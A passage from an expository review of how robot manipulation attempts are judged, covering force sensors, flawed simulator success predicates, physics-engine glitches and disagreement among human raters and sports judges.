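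FORGE, an earlier study of the same tasks, reported that removing force data cut success on the nut from 69% to 40%. Chang and colleagues didn't reproduce this drop, as their policy still succeeded 91% to 92% of the time without force data. Cameras may explain the difference, since FORGE's policy has none. Among the camera-free policies in the table, removing force data lowers success by 20 percentage points on the nut and 29 on the gear, though most of those figures come from a single training run. Force and vision partly duplicate each other here, so the value of a force sensor depends on whether the policy also has cameras.

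The way sensor readings are expressed also affects how well a policy performs. *DexRemo* (2026) tested a robot hand on six object-removal tasks. Policies given the position and orientation of the fingertips succeeded 55% of the time with forces expressed relative to each fingertip and 83% with forces relative to the wrist. If the fingertip data are enough to convert between the two, both policies had the same information, and the 28-point gap reflects only how easily they could use it.

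In *CONTACT*, Saka, Hu and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a real robot taking objects apart. They supplied a gel fingertip sensor's output either as raw pictures of the gel or as a small map of normal and shear forces. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and gel pictures | Cameras and force map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose socket | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Tight socket | 55% | 30% | 70% |
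| Loose plug with lid | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| Flexible tab | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Elastic clip | 15% | 45% | 55% |

On every task, the policy did better with the force map than with pictures of the gel, even though the map, which software calculates from the gel's deformation, shouldn't contain anything that a full recording of the gel lacks. On three tasks, it did worse with the pictures than with cameras alone. Supplying both the map and the pictures lowered success to 0% on the plug with a lid and 20% on the clip. In simulation, with 1,500 attempts per task, the force map raised success by only 2 to 7 points.

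In one of their examples, a centered grasp on the clip and a tilted grasp at its corner looked alike in the camera images, but the tilted grasp produced a lopsided pattern of shear on the fingertip. A judge with the touch data could have told the two apart before the robot began to pull.

Other ablations need careful reading because they change more than one thing. In *FAVLA* (2026), the force-aware policy raised success on gear assembly from 63.3% to 90.0% and lowered peak force from 12.5 to 7.6 N, but it also had a different design. *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026) reports that removing force input lowered average success by 11%. Removing touch input hardly affected apple peeling, but a separate skill that turned the apple kept its own touch input throughout.

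### Haptic feedback in keyhole surgery

The long instruments used to operate through small incisions dull a surgeon's sense of touch, and most surgical robots remove it entirely. Haptic feedback restores some of it by reproducing in the surgeon's hand the forces at the instrument's tip. In two randomized trials, each participant worked both with and without this feedback.

In *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces*, Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020) asked 30 novices to trace circles with a pencil held by a surgical robot, pressing as gently as they could. Haptic feedback reduced the median peak force from 6.43 to 3.57 N, but didn't significantly change the number of errors or the time taken. Participants had some visual help both with and without feedback, because the pencil cast a shadow and the paper gave way slightly.

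In *The effects of laparoscopic graspers with enhanced haptic feedback on applied forces*, Alleblas, Vleugels and colleagues (2017) measured how people judged tissue firmness as well as how much force they applied. Seven surgical residents and 13 medical students used a grasper to feel pairs of pig-tissue slices they couldn't see, then said which slice was firmer or that there was no difference. Switching on the grasper's haptic feedback lowered the average force from 4.6 to 1.7 N in the 12 participants with complete force recordings.

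Haptic feedback made participants more confident but didn't improve their judgments. When the tissues differed, participants using the new instrument were right 63% of the time with feedback on and 69% with it off, a difference that could be chance. This comparison doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that haptic feedback improved judgments. The instrument itself did help, probably because it has less internal friction, since participants were right only 52% of the time with a conventional grasper.

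Surgeons can also learn to judge force by eye. *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* (Trute, Alijani and Erden, 2024) reviews the cues they use, such as changes in the tissue's color, stretch and reflections. It cites several studies in which a lack of haptic feedback didn't harm performance or increase tissue injury. But it also notes that the instrument hides the tissue at the point of contact.

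### What these results imply for judges

Except for the tissue comparisons, the surgical trials and robot ablations measure how well a person or robot acts. If a policy does better with force, the readings gave it useful information that its other inputs didn't. That is a good reason to try the same readings on a judge, but we can't infer the size of the judge's gain from the policy's. As with camera views, a robot can act on what it senses, and a judge can't. Removing a robot's sensor also changes the attempts themselves, whereas a channel ablation leaves them the same.

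Force data could help a judge more or less than it helps a robot policy. Chang and colleagues' peg policy lost up to 18 points without force, but a close-up of the finished peg might be enough to judge whether it is fully in. Their gear policy lost almost nothing without force, but a judge deciding whether the robot pressed the gear too hard would still need the force data.

A sensor can also have an effect that doesn't show up in success rates. In *RoboTacDex* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), adding touch to a policy for unscrewing bottle caps didn't improve the success rate in ten trials, but the failures changed. Instead of spinning without engaging the cap, the hand gripped it and got stuck. That difference may matter more than the success rate to a judge who has to explain a failure.

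### Noise, drift and traces that are hard to read

A wrist sensor measures the contact only indirectly. Its reading combines three things:

reading = contact force + weight of the gripper and part + force needed to accelerate them

A gripper of 1 kg weighs 9.8 N. Tilting it by 10° shifts 1.7 N of that weight into the force sensor's sideways reading, and accelerating it at 2 m/s² adds 2 N. Software can subtract both if it has the correct mass and motion, but any error in those values leaves a force that looks like contact.

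Forces from several contacts can also cancel. If a tilted peg wedges in its hole, the walls may push on it from opposite sides with 20 N each. The net sideways force is then zero, and if the two contacts are 1 cm apart, only a twist of 0.2 newton-meters remains. A judge who looks only at the net force could miss the wedging.

Sensors also drift, so a reading that should be zero slowly moves away from zero. A drift of 1 N hardly matters beside a latch peak of 25 N, but it would hide a touch of 0.5 N on an egg. Chang and colleagues encountered drift in the vertical force on their real robot. The drift and an unrelated software fault together changed their policy's success by at most five points. A judge can reduce the problem by taking the reading just before contact and subtracting it from later readings.

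A sensor can also take readings too slowly to capture an event. If the latch snaps in 5 milliseconds, a sensor that takes 1,000 readings per second gets about five readings of the snap, and a microphone that takes 48,000 gets 240. Saka and colleagues recorded their touch data at 10 readings per second, which is slow enough for the snap to fall between two readings.

Finally, the judge has to understand the trace. Someone who has never seen a good insertion has no reason to know that a sharp drop at 25 N is a good sign and a smooth climb to 40 N may be a bad one. Showing the trace beside the video, with examples from known successes and failures, would let raters compare them. A trained classifier could make the comparison instead, but one trained on a stiff latch may misclassify traces from a softer latch.

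## Does full knowledge of a simulated scene settle the verdict?

A simulator's software calculates everything that happens in an episode, so it doesn't need sensors. It advances the scene in steps of a few thousandths of a second, and at each step it calculates which objects touch, how hard they press on each other, and where everything moves next. A program can save this full state without noise, drift or a blocked view. The state includes only what the software models, however, so a simulator that treats a mug as perfectly rigid has no record of a crack.

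A success predicate is a programmed test that turns part of the full state into a verdict of success or failure. In one of ManiSkill's *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, a set of simulated exercises, a robot has to move a cube to a target. The predicate is

success = (distance from cube to target ≤ 2.5 cm) and (robot nearly still)

Another ManiSkill task counts a drawer as open if it is at least 90% open and has almost stopped moving. Such tests are fast and always give the same answer for the same state, but they cover only what their programmers specified, so a robot that slams the cube into place passes just as one that sets it down gently does.

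### Predicates that test only part of the task

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared predicates with human judgment on 65 household actions, such as closing a fridge or turning on a microwave. The actions come from *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), a large set of simulated kitchens. One policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, attempted each action 100 times. People labeled 3,762 of the 6,500 episodes as successes and the other 2,738 as failures.

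The built-in predicates agreed with these labels on only 69.09% of episodes. In one episode, the robot had to place a mug under a coffee machine's dispenser. The predicate returned success because the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper had moved away, but the mug was lying on its side. In another, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the predicate returned success because the knob's final angle was within the range for low heat. A third predicate tested only whether a blender's lid touched the blender and the gripper was away, so it passed a lid that left part of the opening uncovered.

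The simulator had the mug's orientation, the knob's starting angle and the lid's exact position, so no information was missing. These verdicts were wrong because the criterion in the code was incomplete, and a programmer could correct each one by adding a condition.

### Fixing the conditions before looking at the outcome

Lyu and colleagues' own judge, PROVE, uses pictures instead of the simulator's state. An AI model first lists the conditions for success from the instruction alone. It revises the list after seeing the scene before the robot acts, along with reference pictures of the target object. An image generator then edits the starting scene to show one way the finished task might look, and the model uses this goal image to make the conditions more precise. The model receives the recording only after the list is final. The recording shows six moments from the final second, each seen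 by three cameras, and the model answers "success" only if these pictures confirm every condition.

Given the instruction to turn on a toaster oven by setting its timer, the model first listed four conditions: the timer is above zero, the power light is lit, the control is in the "on" position, and the door is closed. It dropped the door condition when given the starting scene and the light condition when given the goal image.

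| Judge | Agreement with people | Failures passed | Successes failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in predicates | 69.09% | 22.32% | 37.16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, instruction and final second only | 86.12% | 14.50% | 13.42% |
| PROVE, conditions from the instruction only | 82.52% | 17.02% | 17.81% |
| PROVE, adding the starting scene | 87.89% | 18.01% | 7.81% |
| PROVE, adding the goal image (full method) | 96.83% | 5.84% | 1.22% |
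| Full method with GPT-6.1 Sol as the model | 96.88% | 5.81% | 1.17% |

Except in the second and last rows, the AI judge is a much smaller model than GPT-6.1 Sol. The goal image raised its agreement by almost nine points. The image generator never saw what the robot did, so the image contained no evidence about the outcome, and the gain came from the judge making fewer errors. When the model could also look at the goal image while checking the outcome, agreement fell to 90.42%, probably because the image shows only one of several acceptable results.

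GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost 11 points from the full method, but some of that gain may come from new evidence. A picture of a knob in the final second doesn't show which way the robot turned it unless the model can compare it with a picture of the starting scene. PROVE also uses a little information from the simulator, whose records identify the target object for the reference pictures.

### Predicates and the ranking of policies

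Lyu and colleagues then ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting points. The predicates and PROVE disagreed on 8,677 episodes. People who didn't know either verdict watched videos of these episodes and sided with PROVE in 8,280 (95.42%).

| Policy | Success rate by predicates (rank) | Success rate by PROVE (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75% (1) | 46.29% (1) |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98% (2) | 40.11% (4) |
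| PRTS | 66.08% (3) | 43.91% (2) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06% (4) | 41.12% (3) |

RLDX-1 would still rank below PRTS even if every PROVE verdict that the reviewers overturned had wrongly favored PRTS or counted against RLDX-1. Its last place is less certain because it finished only 66 successes behind GR00T N1.5, and the reviewers overturned PROVE's verdict on 117 RLDX-1 episodes.

Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the predicates' success rates, because the error depends on the policy. For these four policies, the predicates' success rates were about 12 to 40 points higher than PROVE's. But in the first test, their success rate for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was 45.8%, below the 57.9% in the human labels.

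### Where the simulator may be right and the people wrong

Agreement with people measures accuracy only if the people are right. One annotator labeled all 6,500 episodes from the instruction, the starting scene and views of the final second, with a full replay available for unclear cases. A second annotator relabeled 1,000 of them and agreed on 95.4%, so PROVE matches the first annotator about as often as another person does. But the annotators, the blind reviewers and PROVE all relied on pictures. If a fridge door looks closed in every view but is open by 2 mm, they may all call it closed, and this would count as agreement.

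Each view was 256 pixels wide. If a view covers 1.5 m of kitchen at the fridge's distance, one pixel covers about 6 mm, and a 2 mm gap at the fridge door takes up a third of a pixel. If the door is 60 cm wide, that gap means it is open by about 0.2°, and the simulator stores that angle exactly. A simulator can also store whether a kettle is on, while a viewer has to notice a small light or the position of a switch.

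PROVE's remaining errors cluster in these cases. Of its 206 errors, 157 involved starting an appliance or closing something completely. Lyu and colleagues attribute such errors to brief events, hidden contact and millimeter gaps that the final frames show poorly. If these two groups contain only the five actions the paper lists, they cover 500 episodes, and PROVE was wrong on about 31% of them, compared with less than 1% of the other 6,000. Some of the errors may be mistakes by the annotator, who could not see the predicates' verdicts.

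People who know the exact hinge angle may still disagree about how small a gap counts as closed. The verdict also depends on which moments are judged. Under Nasiriany and colleagues' standard protocol, an episode succeeds if it meets the predicate's conditions at any moment before time runs out, whereas PROVE judges the final second. If a robot places a mug correctly and then knocks it over, the two rules give opposite verdicts.

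### An audit of the predicates themselves

In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the predicates of 142 tasks from RoboCasa365 and two other simulated benchmarks. An AI model compared each instruction with the predicate's code, suggested up to four situations in which the two might conflict, and tried to create them in the simulator. A second model then judged pictures of the result without seeing the code. This process found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two people independently confirmed all of them.

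| Cause | Defects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | A bottle passes as shaken after the robot merely lifts it |
| Indirect signal | 16 | A computer mouse passes as placed while the gripper still holds it 21 cm above its stand |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | A figure 8 fails because it is upside down, though it looks the same |
| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup passes as inside it |
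| Brief success | 3 | A stack of blocks passes while it is toppling |

In the mouse example, the predicate checked the command sent to the gripper, not the position of its fingers. The command to open had gone out, but the fingers hadn't yet moved. The full state included the force of the fingers on the mouse, and Song and colleagues used that force in their repaired predicate. They also required the conditions for success to hold for one second, which excludes the toppling stack.

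A predicate can also compare the right quantity with the wrong target. *Faster and Better?* (2026), another audit, reports that restored RoboCasa scenes could be scored against targets from a newly generated scene, which could reverse a saved verdict. In one task, the robot had to move drinkware between counters, but the source and destination were the same counter, so the task counted as successful from the start.

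Song and colleagues' results for RoboCasa365 are hard to reconcile with those of Lyu and colleagues. Song and colleagues found 18 defects in RoboCasa365, only one of which made valid results fail. They repaired the predicates and rescored episodes from 13 affected tasks, and the ranking of the policies stayed the same. The largest change was for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, with 6.1% of its verdicts changing. For this same policy, Lyu and colleagues found that predicates had marked 1,398 successful episodes as failures.

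The audit may have missed defects, and the two studies differed in their tasks and in how they scored episodes. But the annotator may also have passed some attempts that the predicates had rightly failed. The audit couldn't settle this because it counted a defect only when pictures clearly showed the predicate was wrong.

### When the answer requires a long calculation

A complete log is too large for a person to read. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that RoboCasa, the simulator RoboCasa365 builds on, takes a step every 2 milliseconds. At that rate, a 30-second episode has 15,000 steps. If the scene has 50 moving parts and each needs 13 numbers for its position, orientation and velocity, the log contains almost 10 million numbers, not counting contacts or forces. A program can search them in moments, but only for something its programmer has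 defined.

Some verdicts also depend on forces that never acted during the episode. One example is the 1 kg metal block from earlier, which two fingers hold by friction with a coefficient μ of 0.5. If each finger presses with 12 N, friction can supply at most 12 N along the block's sides, and 9.8 N of that already supports its weight. The block will slip if something pushes it down with more than 2.2 N, up with more than 21.8 N, or horizontally along its sides with more than √(12² − 9.8²) = 6.9 N. If nothing pushed the block during the episode, the log shows only a steady hold, so someone has to calculate these limits.

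To find out whether a grasp would resist a push from any direction, a program has to consider twists as well as forces. Let F be the total outside force on the object, including its weight, and τ the total outside twist about its center. The grasp holds if the fingers can supply forces f₁, f₂ and so on, at contact points p₁, p₂ and so on measured from the center, such that

Σ fᵢ = −F and Σ pᵢ × fᵢ = −τ

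At each contact, the sideways force can be at most μ times the pressing force, which can't exceed the gripper's strength.

A computer can solve this quickly for one push. But force and twist each have three components, so specifying a direction in this six-dimensional space takes five angles. Trying ten values of each angle requires 100,000 calculations for one moment, and repeating this at all 15,000 steps requires 1.5 billion. Geometry sometimes offers a shortcut, since two fingertips that each touch the object at a single point can't resist a twist about the line between them, however hard they press. More efficient methods exist for rigid objects, but if the object is soft or the gripper reacts to the push, each push may need its own simulation.

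An ideal observer would still get every answer right, but a real judge may have to approximate. One option is to do the calculations in advance and train a network on the results. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) cites Dex-Net, which learned from synthetic examples with calculated labels to judge how robust a grasp is.

### When the simulated contact is false

Zhou and colleagues found that a simulator's log can contain contacts that never happened, even in the simulated world. In one episode, the policy LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the predicate returned failure. The jump happened between two video frames, so a viewer would see the can fly but not what launched it.

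PhysX, the software that calculated the physics, had reported that the can was deep inside the basket's wall. In 35 episodes that the researchers traced, the two surfaces were typically 15 mm apart when the step began. A fixed threshold in the software made it misjudge thin walls. Over 99 such events, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm, which PhysX removed within one step. Moving an object that far in 4 milliseconds gives it a speed of

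21.5 mm / 4 ms = 5.4 m/s

which is enough to throw it out of the basket.

Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell from the log alone whether the robot would have succeeded without this error, so they replayed the same recorded actions but briefly limited how fast PhysX could push the affected object away. On five tasks that involved putting or stacking objects in containers, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with a false ejection became successes, and 10 of its 19 successes with a false ejection became failures. Because these reruns repeated fixed actions, they don't measure how reliable the policy is, as repeated trials would. When the researchers corrected the threshold and let the policy make new attempts, it succeeded in 98 of 100, compared with 89 of 100 before.

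Song and colleagues encountered a similar problem in a task where robots had to press a bell. The predicate returned success whenever the simulator reported a contact, but the simulator sometimes reported one across an air gap of up to 2 cm. One policy lost all its successes on this task once the repaired predicate required the gripper to touch the bell.

False ejections probably explain little of the disagreement in Lyu and colleagues' test. RoboCasa uses different physics software, MuJoCo, and Zhou and colleagues found suspicious ejections in only 5 of 300 RoboCasa episodes.

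The difference between the two programs is a reason to be cautious about simulated contact. When the researchers placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, it was thrown out in 91% of them in PhysX and 5% in MuJoCo with its default settings. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which physics programs disagreed with each other and with recordings of real impacts. A predicate can therefore give the right verdict on a simulated episode that would have ended differently on a real robot. Simulated tests can still be informative. With the corrected threshold, they ranked five models in the same order as tests on a real robot.

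### Predicted videos of failed actions

A learned world model replaces the physics equations with a neural network that predicts the results of a robot's actions. If the network predicts only video, a judge has no list of contacts or forces to consult.

Xu and colleagues tested such a model on 15 action sequences that had failed when a real robot arm used them to pick up and place a cup. Three raters who had not seen the real outcomes watched the model's predicted videos and, by majority vote, judged 8 of the 15 to be successes. In one example, the real gripper let go, but the predicted video showed it still holding on.

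The model had learned about this scene only from successful demonstrations. The researchers then trained it further on a mix of successful and failed attempts, after which the raters judged none of the 15 videos to be successes. They also judged all five of its videos of successful actions to be successes, up from three before, so the model hadn't just learned to predict failure every time. These are small numbers. In a larger simulated test with a different model, similar training cut the share of failed actions that the model scored as likely successes from 80% to 30%, but raised the share of successful actions that it scored as likely failures from 31% to 38%.

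The raters agreed closely and may have described the predicted videos correctly. But the videos incorrectly predicted what the robot's actions would do, so watching them more carefully wouldn't have helped. Xu and colleagues had run the actions on the real arm, so they knew that the actions had failed.

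## Why do raters disagree about behavior they can all see?

Xu and colleagues' three raters agreed closely about videos that misrepresented what the robot's actions would do. Yet raters can disagree about an accurate, clear recording. For example, one rater might give 5 out of 5 to an episode in which a robot puts a glass on a shelf, while another gives it 3.

One rater may have made a mistake, such as looking away just as the glass tapped the shelf, and might give a different score tomorrow. The raters may also interpret the same pictures differently: one may think the glass touched the shelf's edge, while the other thinks it passed in front. Or they may agree on what happened but apply different criteria, like the warehouse manager and the glass owner in the earlier example, who valued speed and quiet differently.

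Perfect attention would prevent the slip, and a complete record of contacts would settle whether the glass touched the edge. Neither would remove a difference in the raters' criteria.

### Repeated ratings, discussion and rubrics

Three simple tests help to tell these sources of disagreement apart.

| Source | The same rater scores the episode again weeks later | The raters compare what they saw | The raters follow a written rubric |
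|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The score may change | One rater notices the mistake | A checklist may prevent some slips |
| Different readings | The scores mostly stay the same | They dispute what happened | The disagreement mostly remains |
| Different criteria | The scores mostly stay the same | They agree on what happened but not on the score | The disagreement shrinks |

Repeated ratings give a measure of how much of the disagreement is due to slips. If slips are independent and the raters are equally consistent, then

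correlation between stable opinions = correlation between two raters / correlation of one rater with themselves

Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.60. If each rater's repeat scores also correlate at 0.60 with their own first scores, dividing the correlation between raters by the correlation within each rater gives 1, and slips explain why the raters' scores don't correlate better. If the repeat scores correlate at 0.80 instead, the result is 0.75, so the raters also differ in some lasting way.

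Discussion can show whether a lasting disagreement is about the facts or the criterion, as long as the raters list what happened before they defend their scores. But a hesitant rater may give in to a confident one, so private ratings of new episodes afterward are better evidence than agreement during the discussion.

A rubric is a less clean test because it can direct attention as well as fix the criterion. Raters who follow one also may not have changed their minds about what good behavior is. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, had two engineers use a rubric to grade videos of 908 successful simulated episodes as high, medium or low quality. For moving one object near another, a medium grade allowed at most one collision, one drop and two attempts at grasping. The engineers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa,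 was 85%. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 85% is high for episodes that had all succeeded, but we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the rubric because we have no grades from before the engineers received it.

### Why a ninth rater adds almost nothing

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, asked eight people to rate the quality of 800 videos on a scale from 1 to 5. The videos showed a simulated robot attempting ten tasks, and 63% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers report a single-rater correlation of 0.821. From a correlation r between individual raters, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters, meaning how closely it would correlate with the average of another, similar panel:

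R(k) = k · r / [1 + (k − 1) · r]

For eight and nine raters, this gives

R(8) = 8 × 0.821 / (1 + 7 × 0.821) = 6.568 / 6.747 = 0.9735

R(9) = 9 × 0.821 / (1 + 8 × 0.821) = 7.389 / 7.568 = 0.9763

so the ninth rater adds about 0.003. The reliability that Xue and colleagues measured for eight raters was slightly lower than predicted. It averaged 0.951 across the ten tasks by a statistic that also penalizes differences in harshness, and 0.959 when they pooled all the videos and compared half the panel with the other half. Working backward from 0.951 gives a single-rater figure of about 0.71, and a ninth rater would then add 0.005, which is still very little.

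A panel's average score can be highly reliable even when the raters don't share a criterion. If fifty raters' scores correlated at only 0.3, their average would have a reliability of 0.955, about the same as that of the eight raters in BOT-Scale. Personal tastes average out across a large panel just as slips do, so the average can be very stable even when many of the raters would reject it.

### Do raters still agree when every episode succeeded?

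Raters can easily agree that a robot that drops the mug deserves a lower score than one that delivers it. A set of videos that mixes successes and failures may therefore produce high agreement even if raters disagree about which successes are better. The reliability figures for BOT-Scale come from such a set.

*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reports rater agreement on successful episodes separately. Fifteen raters scored 105 simulated episodes from 1 (failure) to 5 (perfect) without knowing which of three policies had produced each one. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between episodes. The rest comes from the raters, including their harshness, preferences, interpretations and mistakes.

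| Episodes | One rater | Average of 15 raters |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 81 successes only | 0.58 | 0.95 |

So 42% of the variation in individual scores for successes came from the raters. That share could be this large even if they disagreed no more about successes than about failures, because successes resemble each other, which leaves less variation between episodes. If the raters added the same amount of variance in both sets, the drop from 0.82 to 0.58 would mean only that the variance in quality was about 30% as large among the successes.

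The raters' average scores suggest that their criteria depended on the task. For closing a drawer, they preferred smooth movement, and their scores correlated at 0.54 with low jerk, meaning gradual changes in acceleration. For inserting a peg, the correlation was −0.55 because they preferred episodes in which the robot aligned the peg precisely with the hole, and these weren't the smoothest. Both correlations are rough because they come from only 14 successful drawer episodes and nine successful peg episodes.

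Genua and colleagues also compared the policies using measurements from the simulator. By their index of geometric precision, Diffusion Policy was best, with an average of 0.75, and ACT was worst, with 0.64. By jerk, which is lower when motion is smoother, ACT was clearly the best, with about half as much as either of the others. A better recording wouldn't reconcile the two rankings, because lapses of attention and blocked views don't affect these calculations. Choosing the best policy overall requires deciding how much precision matters compared with smoothness.

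### Labels made by a model and checked by people

Some of the researchers behind FailBench later built *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection with more detailed labels. It contains 2,301 episodes from real robots, labeled for task completion, harm, retries and whether the robot could still recover after failing. GPT-6.1 Sol made the first labels from the videos and instructions, and it could request close-ups or extra frames.

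People then reviewed 756 episodes in which the model's label was uncertain, its label conflicted with the original dataset's, or its label for the whole task conflicted with its labels for the separate steps. Reviewers kept the model's label for task completion in 73.2% of these episodes, for severity of harm in 82.4%, and for number of retries in 89.4%. Among failures, they kept its label for recoverability in 90.8%.

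The flagged episodes are the hard third of the collection. When people checked 400 randomly chosen episodes from the rest, they left every label unchanged in 90% of them. If that sample is typical, reviewers would leave at least about 84% of all the first completion labels unchanged. But the reviewers could see the model's labels, which may have made them more willing to accept those labels. The figures also don't measure how often two people would disagree, because they compare a model with a person, and a changed label may only mean that the model missed something.

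In a separate test, two reviewers watched 200 pairs of episodes without seeing any labels or scores and said which episode in each pair was better. They agreed with each other on 88% of the pairs, and with RoboGrade's own quality score on 80% on average. Navasardyan and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the reviewers had sometimes overlooked a brief retry or a harmful event. The reviewers had also sometimes used different criteria, preferring the faster robot although the score doesn't count speed.

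### Evaluators in the room with the robot

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes 612 comparisons of seven policies at seven universities, made by evaluators who weren't limited to recordings. In each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene, chose a task and ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they were. The evaluator then scored each attempt's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why.

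In RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues let evaluators choose their own reasons for preferring a policy. Evaluators regularly gave both attempts the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because the robot moved more swiftly or confidently. They could see and hear the robot directly, so a poor recording can't explain why they valued qualities the progress score omits. But RoboArena used only one evaluator per comparison, so it doesn't show how often a second person in the same room would have disagreed.

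Navasardyan and colleagues later compared their quality score with RoboArena verdicts. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, the score matched the verdict in 91% of cases. The exceptions came from different definitions of success. An evaluator might credit a robot for lifting an object it later dropped, while RoboGrade requires the goal to hold at the end.

The agreement was much weaker when both attempts had succeeded. Among pairs that the evaluators judged equivalent, RoboGrade's scores were tied in only 35%. The scores usually differed because RoboGrade deducted points for retries and minor harm, which the evaluators seem to have considered unimportant. But when evaluators preferred one of two successes with equal progress scores, including these deductions raised agreement with them from 20% to 70%. So retries and minor harm seem to have mattered to evaluators in some comparisons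 but not in others.

The evidence from robots therefore shows that raters use different criteria, but not how much they would still disagree if they had full information. Most of these raters saw only video. Even the evaluators in the room judged by watching, so they couldn't tell how hard a gripper squeezed or whether a hidden latch had engaged.

### Fouls with unlimited replays

Sports offer a closer test, because officials often have several camera views and sometimes precise measurements. Accurate tracking can settle whether a ball crossed a line, or whether an attacker was ahead of the defenders when a teammate passed the ball, since both depend only on positions and timing. The severity of a foul also depends on how a referee applies the rules.

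In *Towards AI-Powered Video Assistant Referee System (VARS) for Association Football*, Held, Cioppa and colleagues (2024) showed 77 incidents to 15 certified referees, each with more than 200 official games. The referees saw three camera views at once and could replay them, slow them down or step through them frame by frame for as long as they liked. For each incident they chose between no offense, an offense without a card, a yellow card and a red card.

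The referees' average kappa was only 0.213. If chance agreement were 40%, two referees would give the same answer about 53% of the time. Even the seven referees, out of 15, who worked in their country's highest league were unanimous on only 16% of the incidents. They split between two answers on 56% and between three on 28%.

The referees matched the reference answer in 70% of cases for the type of foul, such as a push or a high leg, but in only 60% for severity, even though there were eight types and only four levels of severity. *VARS* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that the reference answers came from one professional referee, who had watched all the views and could play them at any speed. A referee marked "wrong" on severity had therefore disagreed with another referee's judgment.

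Some of this disagreement may come from different readings of the incident, since video doesn't record how hard two players collided. Some may also come from slips, which we can't separate from lasting opinions because the referees judged each incident only once. But one of Held and colleagues' examples clearly involves different criteria. A defender played the ball and also endangered an opponent. Some referees thought playing the ball was enough to avoid a free kick. Others gave a yellow card because they thought the defender had disregarded the danger.

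*SoccerNet-FoulRet* (2026) later found similarly weak agreement when two people judged whether one foul was a valid precedent for another, considering both the physical action and its seriousness under the rules. They agreed on 67% of 502 pairs, with a kappa of only 0.238. That kappa implies a chance agreement of 57%, so they agreed only 10 percentage points more often than two people would by answering at random with the same proportions of yes and no.

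### Dressage and gymnastics

If judges disagree because they miss mistakes, they should disagree less about nearly flawless performances, which contain fewer mistakes. Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *Judging the Judges*, provide data to test this from eight sports with judging panels, including gymnastics, diving and figure skating. They used the median mark to estimate each performance's quality, then measured how widely the marks spread at each level of quality.

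In seven of the sports, judges agreed more as performances approached perfection. But in dressage, where riders guide horses through set movements, judges disagreed more as performances went from average to excellent. This happened at all levels of competition in the data and for every judging position around the arena, so one badly placed judge can't explain it. Heiniger and Mercier's simplest explanation is that the judges disagree about what good dressage is.

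The comparison isn't perfect, because marks close to the maximum have little room to spread, and this alone could produce some of the agreement in the other sports. But it makes the dressage result more striking, since judges there disagreed more despite having less room to do so. A better camera would not have addressed the problem Heiniger and Mercier identified, and when they wrote, the sport's federation was considering new guidelines, a more precise scoring code and more training for judges.

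Gymnastics has gone further in using machines to measure performances. Its international federation, FIG, uses a Fujitsu system that tracks a gymnast's body in three dimensions. FIG's technical committee for men's gymnastics announced in its newsletters that it would expand the system's use at the world championships in Jakarta to support the jury that assesses the difficulty of routines. In September 2025, the committee was still validating elements for the system (FIG, 2025).

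According to another FIG newsletter, the committee was also still defining "technical mastery" so that it could build the definition into the system. A sensor can measure the angle of a gymnast's body, but people have to decide how much deviation is acceptable. Judges used to give the gymnast the benefit of the doubt, but under a new rule in the same newsletter, they should withhold credit when in doubt and leave the coach to challenge the decision. A judge who was equally unsure about the same element would therefore reach opposite verdicts under the two rules.

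### What averaging does to different criteria

Averaging works well against raters' slips. If the slips are independent, averaging eight ratings makes the random error about 2.8 (√8) times smaller than in a single rating. Averaging doesn't correct an error that all the raters share, such as OpenAI's grasping illusion, and when raters use different criteria, the average is a compromise between them.

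Suppose raters who value speed give a fast but noisy success 5 points, and raters who value care give it 2. The average is 4.25 on a panel of six speed raters and two care raters, and 2.75 if those numbers are reversed. Neither average matches any rater's opinion, and the difference between them reflects only who was on the panel. Someone who trains a robot on the average should know that it is a compromise, though it can still be useful if both groups would accept a robot that is fairly quick and fairly quiet.

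Pairwise comparisons have a similar problem. Suppose a robot can put the glass on the shelf slowly and silently, quickly with a light tap, or quickly with a loud bang.

| Choice | Care raters (60%) | Speed raters (40%) | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and silent | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Quick with a tap | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Quick with a bang | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

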